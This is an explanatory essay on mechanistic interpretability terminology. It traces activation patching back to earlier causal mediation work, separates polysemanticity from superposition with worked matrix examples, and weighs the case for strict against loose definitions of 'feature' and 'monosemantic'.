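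Casper's complaint is more convincing for *disentanglement*, a line of research whose goal came from a paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. Its researchers typically train an image-generating model so that each coordinate of its internal representation controls one factor, such as lighting or rotation. These factors closely resemble features. In both cases, researchers want to separate what a network has mixed together.

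The main reply is that disentanglement research usually assumes there are only a few important factors. Six factors can each have their own coordinate in a ten-coordinate space, but 60 sparse factors can't, so a researcher has to look for directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues suggest that superposition may be one reason disentanglement is difficult. They also ask a different question. Disentanglement researchers try to give the coordinates meanings, while Elhage and colleagues ask why some neurons in image networks lack clear meanings when many others already have them.

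This reply is convincing for the search for overlapping directions but weaker for attempts to train networks without superposition, which resemble disentanglement much more closely. Casper said the disentanglement literature had produced useful methods for building interpretable models while the AI safety community had not. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought ideas from that literature might help in designing such models.

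The older literature also contains a warning for users of SAEs. Joshi and colleagues cite results from 1999 and 2019 proving that hidden factors can't be recovered from unlabelled data without further assumptions. For example, two independent factors that follow bell curves with the same spread form a round cloud of points. The cloud looks the same after any rotation, so no one can tell from the data which two axes produced it. If the factors are sparse, most points away from the centre lie near the axes, and the cloud looks more like a cross. SAEs rely on this sparsity to identify directions, so the theorems don't rule them out. But anyone who knew the theorems had reason to ask from the start whether two SAEs would find the same latents.

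### Probes and the random-network problem

Mechanistic researchers kept the word "probe", so the new vocabulary didn't cut them off from the earlier literature on probes. NLP researchers used probes widely from about 2016, for example to predict a word's part of speech from a model's activations, and soon found problems with them. In studies from 2018 and 2019, many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, unless the experimenters designed their comparisons carefully. Other researchers pointed out that a probe may learn a property itself instead of reading it from the activations, or may find information that the network never uses.

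The 2025 controversy over SAEs and randomly initialised transformers resembled this earlier one. In both, a score meant to show what a network had learned was also high for a network that had learned nothing. A probe needs labels and an SAE doesn't, but the same control experiment exposes the weakness in both. Saphra and Wiegreffe had already warned in 2024 that many criticisms of probes also apply to SAEs. The two groups shared a word here, so the repetition can't be due to renaming, and unfamiliarity with the literature seems a better explanation.

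### Patching before it had that name

The critics' strongest example is activation patching. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used a framework from statistics to study how the language model GPT-2 chooses pronouns. The framework separates direct effects from indirect ones. For example, a drug may affect a patient's health directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, which has its own effect. The aspirin is called a *mediator*. In a language model, the input corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

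Given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. Vig and colleagues define three effects:

- The *total effect* is the proportional change in the ratio when the word changes: 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.
- The *indirect effect* of a neuron is the change when the prompt still says "nurse" but the neuron takes the value it would have had for "man".
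- The *direct effect* is the change when the prompt says "man" but the neuron keeps its value for "nurse".

Measuring the indirect effect is the same procedure as activation patching. If copying one neuron's value from the "man" prompt raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, that neuron's indirect effect would be 1. The study found that a relatively small part of the network was responsible for much of the gender bias, and that some components amplified or suppressed one another's effects.

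*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) used interventions to test a specific algorithm. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "Dance" entails "move", but "not" reverses the relation, so "not move" entails "not dance". BERT, a language model, was trained on a standard dataset and correctly classified 94.4% of the examples without "not" but only 2.2% of those with it. After training on some negated examples, it reached 90.0% on negated examples with different words.

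The researchers then asked whether BERT solved the task as a simple program would, by storing the relation between the two words and reversing it if "not" was present. A probe could show that BERT's activations contained the relation, but not that BERT used it. The researchers therefore changed BERT's internal states to see whether its answers changed as they would if it worked like the program. On large subsets of the examples, the answers did. This was an early form of what is now called an *interchange intervention*, which replaces the internal state thought to store a variable with the corresponding state from another example.

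Saphra and Wiegreffe credit these two papers with the first applications of activation patching to neural networks, whereas Nanda, in his guide, credited a 2022 paper on editing a model's factual knowledge. The name probably contributed to the mistake, because someone who searches for "activation patching" won't necessarily find a paper about "causal mediation". Later researchers did add to the method, for example with path patching, which follows an effect along chosen routes and helped to find the indirect-object circuit. But the older papers already gave a precise account of direct and indirect effects. Geiger and colleagues also had a way to test a complete hypothesis about an algorithm, which could have helped researchers who wanted to know what a circuit computes.

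### Progress without the three words

Researchers in the NLP tradition also built on each other's results. Critics showed that probes reveal correlations, and Vig and colleagues responded with a causal method. Geiger and colleagues cited that method within the same year and combined interventions with probes. This is good evidence that researchers can accumulate findings about language models without the terms "circuit" and "superposition", though we can't tell from it whether they would have trained SAEs as soon.

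The older tradition's language wasn't especially clear either. Its researchers argued for years over whether attention patterns "explain" a model's output, partly because they disagreed about whether an explanation must be faithful by definition. They made progress by separating faithful explanations, which match what the model does, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that researchers usually settle disagreements about terms through discussion in shared venues. On that view, the lack of shared venues did more damage than the choice of words.

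The newer community also benefited the field by attracting people and money. Charities linked to the effective altruism movement gave millions in grants, and from 2021 a training programme called MATS brought in many researchers from outside machine learning. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the community with the whole field's new popularity, and report that NLP researchers increasingly called their own work mechanistic as a result. These benefits seem to owe more to concern about AI risk and the rise of large language models than to terms such as "superposition".

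Older theory can also make the new tools more useful. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, start from a limitation of treating activations as sums of features. If a model adds a vector for "duck" to one for "capybara", the sum is the same whether the duck sits on the capybara or the capybara on the duck. Philosophers and computer scientists had debated such problems since the 1980s, and one proposed solution transforms each vector according to its role before adding them:

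r = Ax + By

Here *A* and *B* are fixed matrices, so swapping *x* and *y* gives a different result. If a language model did something similar, an SAE could find two directions for every concept, one for each role. A thousand concepts would produce 2,000 latents, half of them what Wattenberg and Viégas call *echo features*. Whether real models work this way is an open question. The prediction required both the old theory of composition and the new method of finding directions, so the two literatures complement each other in this case.

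### Signs of a merger

The communities have moved closer since 2024. Casper and Geiger co-wrote the 2025 review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Saphra co-wrote the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which describes how scattered communities "increasingly converged" under the name "mechanistic interpretability". The survey includes Hinton's work and early probing studies in the field's history, and compares today's circuits with 1990s work that extracted simple state machines from neural networks. Joshi and colleagues cite the 2020 paper on gender bias when they introduce activation patching, so at least some recent authors have corrected the attribution.

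They also describe the *sparse shift autoencoder*, a new method that joins the two traditions. It learns from pairs of examples that differ in some concepts, and its designers proved what it can recover. For example, it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data. The proof reflects the older tradition's interest in which factors can be identified from data, and the autoencoder resembles those that interpretability researchers use.

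Surveys disagree about how far the merger has gone. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another survey, says that the clash led to productive dialogue but that academics have not broadly adopted the term "mechanistic". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that researchers have converged under the name, and neither survey gives a count to support its claim. Surveys are also the papers most likely to cite both traditions, because writing one involves reading widely. A better test would be whether an ordinary new paper on circuits or SAEs cites the earlier work it depends on.

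## What has loose terminology cost, and would stricter definitions help?

The best-documented harm comes from treating superposition as another name for polysemanticity. Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. In 2024 a researcher who had also worked as a grant-maker complained that many researchers and funders confused the two, and that this had muddled some research proposals. He wrote that he had lost hours to confusing terminology as a grant-maker, and dozens or even hundreds of hours to his own muddled thinking about concepts as a researcher.

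This is one person's estimate. The larger number covers muddled thinking in general, so we can't attribute all of it to this pair of words. He also said he wrote mainly out of frustration, not because of any particular bad outcome. He found it much harder to estimate the loss from good projects that nobody funded or even thought of, which could be far larger than the loss from wasted hours, or close to zero.

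In the muddled proposals, someone would typically claim that an idea from neuroscience or older machine learning could solve superposition, when the idea almost always dealt with polysemanticity that had some other cause. Such an idea might work for 60 orthogonal features in a layer of 100 neurons, where rotating the axes could give each feature its own axis, but not for 600 features. A funder who confuses superposition with polysemanticity might pay for the rotation, believing that it solves superposition, the harder problem.

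Written definitions did not prevent the confusion. As the same researcher pointed out, *Toy Models of Superposition* and a popular glossary by Neel Nanda had already distinguished superposition from polysemanticity. The word "superposition" may be partly to blame. In quantum mechanics, whether a state is a superposition depends on the axes used to describe it, which is closer to what interpretability researchers mean by polysemanticity.

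### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A network that multiplies two numbers, such as a price *x* and a quantity *y*, shows the difference. Suppose it uses the identity from the modular-addition example,

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

with one ReLU neuron for each bend in its straight-line approximation of the squares. One of these neurons might compute ReLU(x + y − 6). It gives 3 for a price of 8 and a quantity of 1, 3 for a price of 1 and a quantity of 8, and 0 when both are 2. A researcher who varied one input at a time would find that the neuron responds to high prices and to large quantities, and might well call it polysemantic. But the network represents only two quantities and may have dozens of neurons, so there is no superposition.

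The neuron arguably has a single feature, the sum of *x* and *y*. If so, the researcher was wrong to call it polysemantic, and the observation still doesn't support superposition. A researcher could make the same mistake with a direction that tracks entropy. Its activation would rise when a gas gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix, and someone who had never studied thermodynamics would probably report two unrelated meanings.

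Distinguishing "polysemantic" from "in superposition" affects what researchers can conclude from their data. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, and the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them, or less than 2%. This is good evidence that neurons are hard to describe. If "polysemantic" meant "in superposition", the result would also seem to show that GPT-2 has more features than dimensions, which nobody measured.

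### A test for superposition

Elhage and colleagues also gave a mathematical criterion: a linear representation is in superposition if the matrix WᵀW is not invertible, meaning that multiplication by it cannot always be undone. The columns of *W* are the features' directions, and each entry of WᵀW is the dot product of two of them. WᵀW is never invertible when there are more features than dimensions, so the criterion correctly classifies the pentagon as superposition.

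The following example, which is not from the paper, shows where the definition goes wrong. Suppose a two-dimensional layer has a weight matrix W with three columns, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). WᵀW has a row of zeros, so it isn't invertible and the layer counts as being in superposition. But the network has dropped the third feature and stored the other two at right angles.

The same problem affects one of the paper's own networks. Elhage and colleagues use the version without a ReLU as their example of a model without superposition, but it dropped 15 of 20 features, so WᵀW has 15 rows of zeros and isn't invertible.

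Now suppose there are two columns, (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71). The determinant of WᵀW is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the matrix is invertible and there is no superposition by this criterion. Yet the first neuron responds to both features. This result is defensible, because a later layer could separate the two features exactly. The trouble is that the paper also measures superposition in another way, by adding up how strongly the other features project onto a given feature's direction:

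overlap of feature i = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is feature *i*'s direction, scaled to a length of one. The paper treats a feature as being in superposition if this overlap is above zero. In the example it is 0.5 for both features, so the two tests disagree. They disagree about the dropped feature as well:

| Columns of W | Is WᵀW non-invertible? | Do represented features overlap? | Are there more represented features than dimensions? |
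|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | Yes | No | No |
| (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) | No | Yes | No |
| (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) | No | No | No |
| Five arrows in a pentagon | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row is the earlier case of "blue" and "egg" spread over two neurons. Those neurons are polysemantic, even though all three tests rule out superposition.

The ambiguity about dropped features probably does little harm, because readers can guess what the criterion is for. *alternative models of superposition*, a post on LessWrong, describes the pentagon network as representing five features even though WᵀW has a rank of only 2. That count leaves out any features the network has dropped. But the criterion doesn't include this step, so a program that followed it literally would report superposition in the network without a ReLU. Even a definition in symbols depends on a decision that someone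 has to make in words, in this case which features get a column.

### What stricter claims would look like

"Monosemantic" has a similar problem. According to *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026), researchers use at least five criteria for it: a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or can't be split into smaller parts. A unit can meet some of these criteria and fail others, as do two earlier examples, the SAE latent for blue eggs in a network that computes with colour and shape, and the neuron that responds to the sum of a price and a quantity.

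| Criterion | Latent for blue eggs | Neuron for price plus quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on a coherent set of inputs | Yes | Apparently not |
| Reliably detects one concept | Yes | Not a familiar one |
| Has a short description | Yes | Yes, for someone who thinks of the sum |
| Plays a single causal role | No, the network uses colour and shape separately | Yes |
| Can't usefully be split | No, it splits into "blue" and "egg" | Yes, the calculation uses only the sum |

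The paper argues that a unit needs to meet only two conditions to be monosemantic. It must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria are either inconclusive evidence or desirable because they make a unit easier to understand. By this standard, the neuron is monosemantic and the latent isn't, the opposite of what their labels suggest.

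A paper that followed this advice would state which criterion it used and at what level of detail. Leask and colleagues, for example, split the SAE latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, Germany and so on. Those parts may add nothing to an account of which person the model is representing, but they may help a great deal in explaining why its answer mentions Germany. The first condition is the weak point, because researchers seldom know which variables a large model computes with. In 2024, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* met a similar difficulty. It called the assumption of monosemanticity hard to state precisely, and its tentative version referred to "a good description" of the network, which leaves open what makes a description good.

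Joshi and colleagues point out that "feature", "circuit" and "mechanism" can refer to different measurements in different papers. Whichever definitions a paper uses, they want it to state the quantity it is trying to measure, the interventions it considers, and the other explanations that would fit the same evidence.

Their main example is a model's refusal to answer harmful questions. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, researchers can claim that refusal is decodable there. They can't claim that the model represents refusal in that layer, since an earlier layer might affect both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can claim that the activations affect refusal under the conditions they tested. This still wouldn't show that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for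 new ways of tricking the model. They need still stronger evidence to say what would have made the model refuse a particular prompt.

In practice, "we found the refusal feature" might become, with invented numbers, "adding this direction at layer 12 raised refusals from 20% to 70% on 500 prompts, and we did not test whether other directions do the same". The new sentence is less exciting, but another group would know what to reproduce. Joshi and colleagues admit that such precision takes extra effort at the start, and that experiments with interventions need substantial resources.

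Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field itself. In their view, an explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

- It explains the neural network, and not a larger system built around it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network, and not to convenient fictions.
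- It gives a continuous chain of causes from input to output.
- Evidence could show that it is false.

This definition excludes explanations based on a chatbot's written reasoning, because those concern the whole system. It would also exclude a list of labelled SAE latents with no account of what they cause, whoever published it. It avoids the community-based meaning of "mechanistic" that Saphra and Wiegreffe found confusing, but it wouldn't define "feature".

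Their distinction between two kinds of faithfulness would change more papers. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's. Suppose a network multiplies 3 by 5. It might look up the answer in a memorised table, or it might compute 16 and 1, then subtract. Both explanations give 15, so testing outputs can't distinguish them. Researchers would have to check whether 16 and 1 appear inside the network.

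Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adopt three conditions from Harding (2023) for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. To test the last condition, researchers could insert the activations for a plural noun into a sentence with a singular one and check whether the model makes the expected mistake. Researchers usually test only the first two conditions, through detection and causal effect.

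Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend adopting philosophers' distinction between the *vehicle* of a representation and its *content*. The vehicle is the part of the system that carries information, such as a neuron or a direction, and the content is what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers use "feature" for both. If they kept the two apart, they could study what a model represents without assuming that each thing has its own direction. They could also study directions without assuming that people can name what they represent.

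### Has a stricter distinction ever changed an experiment?

The best evidence that loose terminology has caused problems comes from research on introspection in language models, which Williams and colleagues present as a case study. Early experiments measured only how accurately models reported on themselves. But a model might be accurate because it has direct access to its internal states, or because it can guess from what it has learned about similar systems. Philosophers had long distinguished these possibilities in people, and in 2023 Long proposed experiments to distinguish them in models.

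Long then worked with interpretability researchers on such an experiment, which tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs. If the first model were right 60% of the time and the second 45%, for example, the gap would suggest that the first had information about itself that its outputs didn't reveal. If both scored 60%, the first model's accuracy would be no evidence of direct access. The older experiments would have given the same 60% result in both cases, because they measured only the first model's accuracy.

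Philosophers later distinguished between a model detecting that someone has interfered with its internal state and identifying what the new state is about. Williams and colleagues used this distinction to argue that a 2025 experiment at Anthropic had established only the first.

A dispute about "beliefs" went much the same way. Some researchers trained probes to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations, and said this extracted the model's beliefs. Two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann, found that the probes generalised poorly, and objected that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and tested whether changing the activations changed the model's output.

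Most of the people who wrote the case study work at a centre for the philosophy of AI, and they chose examples that support their argument. Neither example involves "feature", "circuit" or "superposition". But in both, a distinction led to a new experiment with a different possible outcome, which is more than tidier definitions alone would achieve.

### The case for leaving definitions loose

Elhage and colleagues preferred one definition of "feature" in 2022, but thought it was probably important not to commit to any definition too early. They cited *Proofs and Refutations* by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, in which a class discusses a theorem that the number of corners of a polyhedron (a solid with flat faces), minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is always 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But the theorem fails for a square picture frame, which can have 16 corners, 32 edges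 and 16 faces, giving 0.

The class could define "polyhedron" so that picture frames don't count, which would protect the theorem. Or they could ask why the frame is different, notice the hole, and look for a theorem that also covers solids with holes. A strict definition at the start would have discouraged them from asking.

If everyone had agreed in 2022 that a feature is one-dimensional by definition, researchers could likewise have dismissed the circle of weekdays as two features. Because the definition was still open, Olah could revise it in response to new evidence. Biologists also used the word "gene" for decades before they knew that genes are made of DNA.

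Some researchers who want clearer terms doubt that definitions can come first. The former grant-maker who complained about superposition admitted that he had no good definition of "feature". He didn't think anyone could find one through philosophy without experiments or at least some mathematics. Williams and colleagues agree that philosophers need to work closely with experiments.

In a 2025 online discussion about the field's foundations, Adam Shai suggested that sloppy use of words like "feature" and "circuit" might even be a good idea for now. When people write that features are the fundamental units of networks, he thinks, they often mean representations or SAE latents, with the unstated condition that these must affect what the model does. He took the many intervention experiments as a sign that researchers understand this condition without writing it down. That is plausible for experienced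 researchers, but a newcomer, or a funder who reads only the proposal, may not know the condition is there.

### Is the field too young for strict definitions?

The argument for waiting is strongest if interpretability is a very young science. Olah and colleagues thought in 2020 that it had no paradigm, and many people still describe it that way. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025), the post Shai was commenting on, argues that the field has always had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism, which models thinking with networks of simple units.

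Interpretability researchers inherited methods as well as the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that representations can add together. In 1959, neuroscientists were looking for the images that most excite a neuron. Perhaps as early as 1998, they described cells with "mixed selectivity", their term for polysemanticity. The first report of polysemantic neurons in deep artificial networks that Sharkey knows of is from 2016.

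On this view, researchers can't excuse vague terms by saying the ideas are new. Sharkey lists the lack of a satisfactory definition of "feature" among the unsolved problems in SAE research, and believes many of the others follow from it. He thinks this research entered a crisis in 2025, although he still expects useful results from it.

His proposed remedy, *parameter decomposition*, divides a network's weights instead of its activations. The parts must add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each part should be as simple as possible. For example, suppose a layer doubles its first input and triples its second. The method can split the layer's weights into one part that doubles and another that triples. If the second input is zero, removing the tripling part changes nothing. Sharkey calls such parts mechanisms, and defines a feature as a property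 of the input that activates a particular mechanism.

This definition connects features to what the network does, and could explain why some features have more than one dimension. But researchers still have to decide how to weigh having few active parts against having simple ones. Shai replaced "parameter" with "activation" in the key passage and found that he could make the same case for the older approach. Sharkey replied that he had not claimed to have a new paradigm, though he still expected the method to reduce confusion about words like "feature" and "circuit". In his post, he wrote that the existing methods were not yet scalable or robust enough to prove useful.

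*mech interp lacks good paradigms*, another LessWrong post, takes the opposite view of the field. It cites Kuhn's claim that research without a paradigm is more or less random fact-gathering. It also describes a thought experiment in which researchers knock out parts of a microprocessor but fail to learn how it works, even though engineers understand microprocessors completely.

The dispute over whether interpretability is pre-paradigmatic is largely about what the term means. Both sides accept that researchers in the field share methods and that those methods leave important questions unanswered. Sharkey himself says the field could reasonably count as pre-paradigmatic if you see it as a branch of machine learning. When Shai asked what difference the answer should make to an ordinary researcher, Sharkey wasn't sure it should make any.

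Sharkey thinks that knowing more neuroscience might have saved interpretability researchers some time, but not a huge amount. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that researchers lost only a modest amount of time by ignoring established terms.

### When looseness helps and when it hurts

A loosely defined term is useful for deciding what to study. Researchers who disagreed about the definition of "feature" could still look for curve detectors, weekday circles and SAE latents, and each discovery gave them a better idea of what a definition would have to cover. Loose terminology also causes few problems when everyone can run the same test, as they can for induction heads.

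Loose terminology does harm when it lets people skip a step in an argument. Someone who equates polysemanticity with superposition has assumed that one explains the other without testing it. Treating a readable latent as part of the model's computation likewise assumes, without a test, that the model uses it. The harm is greatest when the person relying on the claim can't check it, as when a funder reads a proposal or one group builds on another's labels.

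Better reporting would deal with most of these cases without requiring the whole field to agree. A single official definition of "feature" would be riskier, because the people who want more precision disagree about networks as well as terminology. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network contains one ideal explanation of its behaviour, although the most useful account depends on who is asking and why. Williams and colleagues reject the idea of one true way to divide a network into parts. They expect different divisions to suit different purposes, just as biologists may study a cell, an organ or a whole animal. Defining a "feature" as the network's true unit would assume that Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right. A paper that reports which direction its authors changed, by how much and on which prompts is useful to both sides.
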